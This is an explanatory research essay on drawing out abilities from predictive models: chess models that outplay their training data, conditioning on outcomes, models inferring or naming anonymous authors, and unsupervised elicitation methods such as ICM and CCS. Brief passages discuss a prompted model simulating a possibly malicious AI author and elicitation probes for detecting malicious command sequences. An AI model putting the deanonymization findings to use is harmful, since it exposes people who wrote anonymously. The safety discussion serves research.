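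Lowering the temperature can improve play when people make different mistakes, but can worsen it when many make the same one. Suppose 70% of players find the best move in a position and the rest err in different ways. A model that matches these frequencies plays the best move 70% of the time, and always choosing the most likely move raises that to 100%. If instead 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, always choosing the most likely move cuts the model's success from 40% to zero.

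A game contains positions of both kinds. If the common mistake is the most likely move in a share s of them, always playing the most likely move finds the best move in 1 − s of all positions, while ordinary sampling finds it in 0.7(1 − s) + 0.4s. So sharpening helps as long as s is below 3/7, or about 43%. The best move can be the most likely one even if most players miss it, for example when 20% find it and no single mistake is played by more than 10%.

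In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, without giving the models any ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player of that strength should score about 95% against someone rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500.

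They also proved that lowering the temperature is necessary in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have faced any given position. A perfect predictor sampled at T = 1 is then a random mixture of the players. Its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. These results fit the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

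Zhang and colleagues proposed that the failure at 1500 came from too little diversity in the data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. The researchers found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Moves may also vary less because more players agree on the best move, not just because more share a mistake.

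The network may also have been too small. Karvonen's model had the same number of parameters and learned from stronger players, yet it scored 64% against an engine rated 1300, which corresponds to a rating of only about 1400. This comparison is rough because the two studies calibrated Stockfish differently, but it suggests that a network of this size might not get much past 1500 whatever data it is trained on.

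The ratings are also uncertain. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites another chess transformer whose rating differed by about 600 points depending on whether it played people or engines. Zhang and colleagues rated their models against Stockfish, and rated Stockfish on Lichess through games against bots that imitate people. The models' margin over the human caps could therefore be quite inaccurate. The gain from lowering the temperature is more reliable, because the models faced the same opponents at every temperature.

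Those bots were versions of Maia, which offers separate evidence on how far human players make the same mistakes. The University of Toronto CSSLab (2020) trained nine Maia models, each on 12 million games from a different 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1999. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each model plays above its band. They compare the model trained on the lowest band to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

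But when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. In one position, the models predicted that players rated below about 1500 would choose a tempting wrong move, so a majority vote among those players would choose it too.

### Giving more weight to the players who know

A predictor can favor the best move even when most players would make the same mistake, if it gives more weight to the players who avoid that mistake. Suppose 60% of players would make the mistake in a position, while the other 40% would play the best move and, because they know the opening that leads there, reach the position twice as often. The best move then makes up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the recorded moves, so it is the most likely one. The position carries information about who is playing, as the context did with the novices and experts who answered the same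 question.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the averaging out of independent errors. For two experts a and b, they show that a model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert does on a given input and g is the probability that this expert was the one who wrote about it. In other words, experts must tend to write more about what they know better than others do.

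They tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs of invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their text answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%. In the selection experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

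A user can also specify the player's rating. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model whose training games each begin with a code for both players' ratings. The code for rating k is a mix of two learned vectors, "weak" and "strong", with weight (3000 − k)/2500 on the weak one. The formula can produce a code for a rating higher than any in the training games, but the model would have no examples of how a player with that rating moves.

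Putting a player's name in the prompt can also work. *CHSM8* (2026) compares prompting a model with a top player's name to fine-tuning separate models on each player's games. The prompted model predicted the players' moves slightly better by log loss (2.957 against 2.982), while the fine-tuned models matched the exact move slightly more often (55.5% against 54.6%). A short prompt therefore brought out nearly everything that fine-tuning on the player's games did.

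*Mixture of Masters* (2026) argues that training a single model on millions of players may make their individual styles less distinct. It instead trains a separate network on each of several masters and switches between them from position to position. Choosing among players, whether with a prompt or by switching networks, can at most match the best available player in each position, but the resulting game can still be stronger than any one of them would play.

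### Naming the winner before the moves

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post about predictors, titotal imagined a far more advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, with all computer play removed. It might model a world champion extremely well, but titotal expected today's Stockfish to beat it easily, because Stockfish's objective is to win, while the model's is to predict people.

Tom Shlomi replied that a text does not have to present events in the order they happened. If the training records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level when its prompt said White wins. Titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

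Bayes' rule shows what the prompt would do. For a move a in position s,

P(a | s, win) = P(a | s) × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s).

When the model is asked for a win, it gives each move the probability that people play it, multiplied by how much more often than usual the move led to a win. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyses models of this kind, which learn to predict actions from a stated final reward and are then asked for a high one. One of the paper's examples is easy to translate into chess.

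Suppose 10% of players with White choose a strong move that wins 90% of the time, and 90% choose a weak move that wins 10% of the time. Together they win 18% of their games. Half of those wins contain the strong move and half the weak one, so a model prompted with a White win chooses each move half the time. It then wins 50% of its games, compared with 18% for the players and 90% for always choosing the strong move.

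A program could make better use of the predictor by comparing its predictions with and without the winner's name and choosing the move whose probability rose most. Naming the winner multiplied the strong move's probability by five and cut the weak move's by almost half, so this program would always find the strong one. No player writes down the winning chances of every move, so the method would bring out an ability that none of them displays. However, it requires accurate probabilities for rare moves, which have the fewest examples.

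The estimated chance of winning also depends on who was playing. If most opponents fell into a crude trap, the moves that set it look excellent, even though a strong opponent would refute them. Chess has no built-in randomness, but one player's mistakes work like luck for the other. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proves that even with unlimited data, asking a model for an outcome works reliably only if the outcome doesn't depend on randomness in the environment.

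*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) reports this failure in small games, where a standard model asked for a high reward chose moves that a good opponent could punish. The paper instead trains the model on the reward a move would earn against the opponent's best reply. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) extends this approach to games that also involve chance. Both methods relabel the training data, so they go beyond prompting.

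Brandfonbrener and colleagues also state when a request does work. Let α be the share of the data that achieved the requested reward, ε the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, and H the number of steps. If the request is also reduced by whatever reward the model has already collected, then with unlimited data its average reward falls short of the request by at most

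ε (1/α + 2) H².

If nothing is left to chance (ε = 0), the model achieves any reward that appears in the data, including the best possible one if someone achieved it. If nobody achieved the best possible reward, α is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even a large dataset may contain few or no examples of exceptional play. If players find the best move half the time, independently at each turn, a game with 40 best moves in a row occurs about once in 1.1 trillion games. Zhang and colleagues drew on a collection of about one billion. Wins are plentiful, but most required only beating an opponent of similar strength. A model might still generalize from ordinary games to exceptional ones, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues allow for this when the model has a suitably simple structure.

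They also found that a model asked for a high reward cannot in general combine the good parts of different records. Suppose one group of players always opens brilliantly but loses through poor endgames, while another group reaches similar endgames from a different opening and wins them. The brilliant opening always loses in the records, so a model told to predict a win avoids it. Reinforcement learning methods that work backwards from the value of later positions can combine the first group's opening with the second group's endgame play.

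### Asking for more than any player has shown

One way around the weakness of ordinary wins is to prompt for something harder, such as a victory over the strongest engine. But the model's prediction then depends on who is likely to have produced such a game. Suppose one player in 1,000 secretly uses an engine, engine users produce a game of the requested quality half the time, and unaided people do so once in a million games. Given such a game, the probability that the player used an engine is 99.8%. If the training data contains engine games, the request brings out play that some "author" in the data already displayed. If those games have been removed, as in titotal's example, the model has nothing of that quality to reproduce.

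*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about language models in general. It treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what sort of world produced it. If the prompt requests work that no conceivable human society could produce, the model will almost certainly predict an AI as the author. The paper's main concern is safety, because the predicted AI might be malicious and its text dangerous to use.

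They add that requesting more than the model can do increases this risk without improving the result. They suggest trying a series of increasingly improbable requests, measuring performance on each, and stopping when it no longer improves. For chess, that would mean raising the requested rating until the model's measured strength levels off.

Combining what different people know may be a more promising way to outperform all of them. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two facts, where no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. A model trained on 80,000 two-step facts that single experts did know answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple statistical shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the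 intermediate fact, because each written step was then something that at least one expert knew.

This skill exceeds that of every individual source, but it is still made of pieces the sources supplied. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. Zhang and colleagues describe their chess result as removing errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. At low temperature, their models played better than any player in the data by consistently choosing moves that many of those players would have chosen when playing well. Comparing predictions with and without the winner's name could in principle go further, since it would favour good moves that hardly anyone plays, but none of these studies tried it.

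## Can a model be made to report what it has inferred about an author?

Suppose a blogger has typed "my" and is about to mention a spouse. Assume that half of bloggers are men, and that every man has a wife and every woman a husband. A predictor with no information about the author gives "wife" and "husband" equal probability, for a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that assigns 80% probability to one gender, and is right 80% of the time, has an average loss of 0.72 bits. An author's age, country, job and education similarly affect the probabilities of other words. Because an estimate of such a trait stays useful for the rest of the text, it is worth making even when the predictor has limited computation.

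Guesses about an author are a good test of elicitation because authors seldom state the answer in their text, but researchers can often check a guess against the author's profile. People are also poor at some of these guesses, so a model that does much better can't just be repeating what human readers would say. The test is imperfect because bylines, biographies and forum usernames put facts about writers next to their texts, and a base model is trained to predict those words too.

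### Asking directly

The simplest method is to ask the model. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, including age, location and income, from their comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. Llama 2's accuracy rose with size, from 51% at 7 billion parameters to 66% at 70 billion. In one example, a user complained about getting stuck on the way to work waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

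To see how much the models relied on explicit statements, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that removed the places, names, dates and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human labelers had found easiest, and from 69% to 62% on the hardest. The last drop is too small to interpret, because it is the difference between 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13.

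The study scored the models' answers against the researchers' own judgments. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could search the web for the harder cases. The 85.5% therefore measures GPT-4's agreement with well-informed readers and can't show that it is better than people. The researchers could infer 51 of the labels only from a forum's name, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone, which suggests it may be better in some cases. GPT-4 had also already been fine-tuned to follow requests, so its answers don't show how a base model would respond to a plain question.

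### Recognizing one person

By 2026, a model asked the same plain question could sometimes name the author. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from her high school years. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150-word snippets were enough. Claude also identified a Semafor journalist from part of his 2019 book, although that text may have been in its training data. Other models did worse, and Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

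In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), who calls himself a very minor internet personality, reports that when he asked Claude about himself, it replied that it knew nothing. Yet it reliably named him as the author of his prose. If his account is right, asking who wrote the text brought out knowledge of him that asking about him directly did not.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models could name an author from a single text, with no web access, tools or list of candidates. The most convincing data are 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so no model could have memorized them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1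 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

Success depended heavily on how much of an author's writing the model had probably seen. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave the models each author's name and asked how well they knew that author. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. These ratings predicted success far better than Stevens's experience would suggest. He may be among the authors a model knows only slightly, for whom the result also depends on how long the model reasons. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased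 accuracy from 8% to 38%. For very familiar users, the same change increased accuracy only from 88% to 89%.

Stated confidence was also useful, but only for some models. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Across all the public texts, it was right 27% of the time, while its average confidence was 17%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest confidence of the five models and was the least accurate.

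Recognizing a person differs somewhat from inferring a trait, because signed articles and usernames give a model direct practice at connecting texts with names. Part of the evidence for who wrote a text is also in its subject matter. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a forum about C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. Paraphrasing a text with an AI protected the author only partly, because clues in the content remained. Even so, few readers could match thousands of anonymous reviews to their authors, so the result is well beyond what the model could have copied from human guesses.

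The same study shows that direct questions have quickly become more effective. It asked 72 models to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a document's prose, and which of them came up with the ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and the best 2026 models for about 91%. When Desai and colleagues also asked for the observations behind each verdict, Sol's accuracy about the ideas rose by more than 10 points on texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas.

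In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) re-identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. Their system could search the internet, so its success is weaker evidence of what a model has inferred by itself.

### Finding answers that fit together

All these models had extensive further training. A base model may continue a question with what a careless author would have written, and if people are bad at a task, they can't supply many correct examples for the prompt. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get the labels for such examples from the base model itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of answers that support one another.

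An earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for coherence in a model's activations instead of its output. The model reads each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", to remove most of the effect of the added word itself. It then trains a probe, without labels, that converts the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

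(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term prevents the probe from satisfying the first by giving everything a probability of 50%.

Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that reverses when "yes" becomes "no". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS labeled claims by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them. The training objective also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true".

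ICM adds a stronger requirement, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. Let D be a set of examples x with proposed labels y. For each example, the base model reads all the others with their labels and then gives a probability for this one's label. The sum of the logarithms is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples in D).

The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognize and extend. However, a set in which every label is "true" is also very easy to predict. ICM therefore counts logical contradictions, I(D), using simple rules. For example, two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if A is better than B, B can't be better than A. The overall score is

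U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rules allow only one "true" in each pair, which leaves four possible labelings. Two of them favor honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other, so each label is hard to predict from the others. If the model gave each label a probability of 50%, the score with α = 50 would be about −139. If it gave each label 90% under the labeling that favors honesty both times, the score would be −21. Favoring dishonesty both times would be just as regular a pattern, but the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty, which counts against that labeling.

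A thousand yes/no examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, so ICM can't check them all. It starts by labeling a few examples at random, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label the model considers most probable given the rest. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the best score. It needs this repair because the scoring formula, as printed, penalizes contradictions only lightly. With α = 50, raising one label's probability from 90% to 94% is enough to offset a contradictory pair.

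ICM then keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, because a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck with bad early labels. The chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by d is exp(−d/T). T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step, which cuts the chance of keeping a 5-point drop from 61% to 2%. The search visits each example two to four times on average. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning the same base model.

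The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples by label source. The reference labels are the correct ones, except on Alpaca, where each came from a single person. CCS needs no labels, and its figures are for its best layer and direction.

| Task | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
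| Is an answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post is by a man? | not reported | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, performance dropped, so ICM's mistakes seem to fit the model's own understanding of the task. Starting the search from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them. Without the consistency rules, results on TruthfulQA were a little worse, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

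The TruthfulQA result may be inflated. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* points out that the consistency rule for that dataset depended on which answers shared the same correct label. If a question had several false answers and one was obviously false, the rule could label the others false too.

ICM also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used a variant of it to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a model on those labels to score replies, then used the scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant matched one trained from production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another Anthropic model judged both assistants, so the comparison doesn't directly measure what users would prefer.

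With Claude 4 Sonnet, the scoring model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels. On two difficult test sets, where most of the scoring models were close to chance, the model trained on those human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently supplied something that ICM could not extract from the base model.

### The author-gender test

Wen and colleagues chose the task of guessing an author's gender because they wanted one on which base models clearly outperform people. Each example paired a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. The posts came from a public collection of blogs whose authors had reported their own gender. The only consistency rule was that the answer had to reverse when the posts were swapped.

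Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, labeled 48 pairs for use as examples and 100 more to estimate human performance. They were right 60% of the time on the 100 pairs and 53.8% of the time on the 48, compared with 50% for guessing. With ICM's labels, Llama 3.1 70B reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% it reached with correct labels. Prompting it with the annotators' labels did worse, as did asking commercial chat models directly. Labels barely better than chance therefore failed to bring out much of what the model could do, although other ways of using weak supervision might do better.

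The human estimate is rough. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone could move it by about 10 points in either direction, which isn't enough to close a gap of 20. The 53.8% seems to average the five people's separate judgments, since it matches 129 correct labels out of 240 and no whole number of pairs out of 48 gives that percentage. A majority vote among them might have been more accurate. They also had no particular training in the task.

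Classifiers simpler than a language model can also beat people at this task. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, cites a 2002 result in which a simple classifier predicted authors' gender from vocabulary and grammar with about 80% accuracy. This matches ICM's figure, but the texts were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the clues are evidently common in ordinary prose, and people make poor use of them. ICM's result may also partly reflect memorization, since Llama could have seen some of these blogs, along with their authors' profiles, in pretraining.

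In a January 2026 re-test, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* got about 75% from the same base model by asking directly, compared with about 65% in the original experiments. It got about 78% with correct labels, which left a gap of only about 3 points for elicitation to close. The paper doesn't establish why asking directly worked better than before, but the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama more likely to continue with a number than a word.

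One round of a much simpler method, bootstrapping, was enough to match correct labels. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its first answers included in the prompt as solved examples. Random labels made the model worse at this task than a prompt with no examples. The simple methods had a limit on other tasks. For GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the full set of correct labels, over ten times as many as in the original experiments, improved accuracy by about 10 points, but using more of the model's own labels mostly gave no improvement.

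When the same researchers ran the published ICM code on the gender task, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. But one of Wen's co-authors had independently replicated the original findings with a different base model and separate code, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Direct questions and bootstrapping both bring out a base model's ability to judge authors' gender well, so confidence in that ability doesn't depend on explaining the discrepancy.

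Wen and colleagues compared only the answers, so their experiment doesn't show that a model uses this inference when it predicts ordinary text. During pretraining, the model might have learned to associate writing styles with gender mainly from biographies and profiles, where the author's gender directly affects the next word. It might then estimate gender only when the context makes it useful. Testing this would require changing the estimate inside the network and checking whether the odds of "husband" and "wife" shifted, much as Karvonen changed a chess model's estimate of the players' skill and measured how well it played.

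### When another distinction is easier to find

ICM can recover a concept only if the concept is salient, meaning the model can readily make the distinction from the inputs and task description alone. Wen and colleagues designed a task that does not meet this condition. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The prompt asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

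Any language model can detect the word "sun", so the failure doesn't show a limit on what the model can do. The task description didn't identify the preference, and no amount of agreement among the model's own answers could identify it. A few labeled examples would supply the missing information, which is very small in total. Eliciting gender worked without examples because the question named the trait.

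Naming the concept isn't always enough, however. Canavan and colleagues tested methods of this kind on data where another property competes with the one in the question. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM, which takes a lot of compute, and also tested CCS and other probes. Some probes used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on simple statements with known answers, here comparisons of numbers, and applies it to the harder task.

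In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. When the prompt added that a professor favored one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature.

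Another test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly labelled statements by political leaning, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still gave labels that matched its political leaning more closely than the facts. In a similar test with online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. The political result is a problem for eliciting what a model knows, because the methods picked up political leaning, which reveals a good deal about the speaker, when the prompt asked about something else.

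Real data may also be unbalanced. Canavan and colleagues had models distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, after training on sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (0.5 is chance). When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

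Even with balanced data, results on the commands were poor. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to features such as answer length. A method could also have gained accuracy by recognizing who wrote the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and no steps in the malicious ones.

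On math, two of the probe methods, CCS and PCA, did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers.

The remaining problem is that some questions have no answer the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the math and intermediate scores to the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the math. The ideal is 100%, and a method that scored both kinds of claim alike would get 50%. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but every method that didn't use correct labels for the task stayed below 60% on this measure. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically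 liberal answers as correct.

They tried two remedies. The first was to train a probe with both the CCS objective and the labeled number comparisons, so that the comparisons might rule out irrelevant concepts. The second was to combine 128 or 256 different probes, in the hope that at least some had found the right concept. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the rest or its accuracy on the easy comparisons. Combined PCA probes were the only method to favor factual correctness over political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but they didn't solve the same problem with toxic comments. With either remedy, no method scored above 0.75 on the unbalanced commands or above 60% on the mixture of math and politics.

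The researchers could detect these failures because they had correct answers for a test set, but someone using the same methods on a question nobody can answer could not check the results this way. In the January re-test of ICM on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Only a comparison with the correct labels showed when the search should have stopped.

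## Can the reasoning an author left unwritten be brought out as text?

An author's gender or home city stays the same throughout a text, but the author's reasoning changes from sentence to sentence, and most of it is left unwritten. A published proof omits the steps its author found obvious, along with all the failed attempts. A reader who can reconstruct the missing steps is more likely to guess the next line, so a good text predictor should benefit from reconstructing them too. Several groups have trained models to write out such reconstructions, judging each one by how much it helps predict the real text.

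In statistical terms, the reasoning is a latent variable, something that helped to produce the data but doesn't appear in it. If x is the text and z is a possible line of thought behind it, then

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z),

where the sum runs over all possible lines of thought. The novices and experts who answered the same question are a simple case in which z has only two values. A network can keep its estimate of z in its activations and output only the resulting probabilities. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, note that writing z out would give no advantage in principle to a model that already predicted text perfectly.

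Real models do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, so writing out intermediate steps can help them with reasoning that needs more.

### Scoring a thought by what it predicts

Suppose a text reads "The train left at 9:40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at", and continues with "11:05". A model gives that continuation a probability of 20%. If the model first writes a thought that adds 85 minutes to 9:40, the probability rises to 80%. The value of the thought is

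log₂ 0.80 − log₂ 0.20 = 2 bits.

A thought about how often trains run late might lower the probability to 10%, so its value would be −1 bit. This score works on any text because nobody has to judge the thoughts.

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They compute the probability without a thought using a running average of the model's recent weights. They prove that averaging the model's predictions over its thoughts improves on the prediction without a thought by at least the average reward. For example, if the model writes each of the two thoughts about the train half the time, the average reward is 0.5 bits. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45%, which is 1.17 bits better than the 20% without a thought.

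Each training step compares several thoughts about the same token (16 in most experiments) and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. The probability without a thought contributes equally to every score, so it cancels out of the comparison. The published update therefore favors the best thought in the group even when the model would have predicted better with no thought.

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an earlier version of this approach. Their model writes a short thought after every token, and each thought is rewarded for how much better it predicts the next few tokens than the other thoughts at that position do. They score several tokens so that the reward depends more on meaning than on the exact next word. A small extra network sets how much the thought affects the prediction, which limits the harm from bad thoughts early in training. Two learned markers open and close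 each thought. Both start with the model's internal representation of a dash, because writers often use dashes to mark a pause.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, use a simpler reward. The model reasons and then commits to a prediction, which earns 1 if it matches the real continuation and 0 otherwise. They warn that rewarding helpfulness, as Zelikman and colleagues do, encourages a shortcut in which the thought just repeats the token the model is trying to predict. The lower bound limits this shortcut. If a model only samples guesses from its original probabilities and copies them, averaging over the guesses gives back the original probabilities, so the average reward for helpfulness can't be positive.

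Requiring an exact match rejects some valid continuations. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) points out that a text can continue in several valid ways, whereas a math problem has a definite answer. "Its destination just after eleven" would be a good ending for the sentence about the train, but it would get no reward. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) instead has a second model judge whether the generated continuation is close enough to the real one, for example in meaning or factual content.

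### What the models gained

The table compares benchmark scores with and without training on thoughts. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GSM8K, answered directly | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 36.3% | 47.2% |
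| Dong and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MMLU-Pro | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SuperGPQA | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Math and science average | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | Math and science average | 42.8% | 61.3% |

Thoughts helped much less with prediction. Zelikman and colleagues found little improvement on the average token, and most of the gains were on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

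Dong and colleagues trained a model on 4,428 competition math problems and their solutions, using only positions where a smaller model was uncertain about the next token. On the easiest of their three groups of test positions, the original model's top guess was right 41.6% of the time. When they asked it to reason before guessing, its accuracy fell to 3.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.1%. Most of that increase recovered accuracy the model already had without reasoning, leaving a net gain of 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't include a model trained to predict the same texts directly, so part of that gain may come from practice on similar math texts.

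The GSM8K result also looks modest compared with what a prompt can do. Zelikman and colleagues told the model to think step by step and took a majority vote over eight answers. It solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 problems this way without hidden thoughts. Adding hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7%, or nine more problems.

The largest gain in the table, 18.5 points for the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, came from training on thoughts with only 250 million tokens of text. The comparison model had trained on 20 trillion tokens in total, slightly more than the model trained on thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues then gave both models the same further training, first on worked solutions and then on math problems with checkable answers, and the lead shrank to 2.8 points. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the comparison model rose from 54% to 74% with this further training, while the model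 trained on thoughts went from 79% to 78%. Much of the original gain therefore came from abilities that ordinary later training also brings out. The remaining lead did not hold on every measure. On science questions, averaged over four sampled answers to each, the comparison model was ahead, 66.9% to 64.8%.

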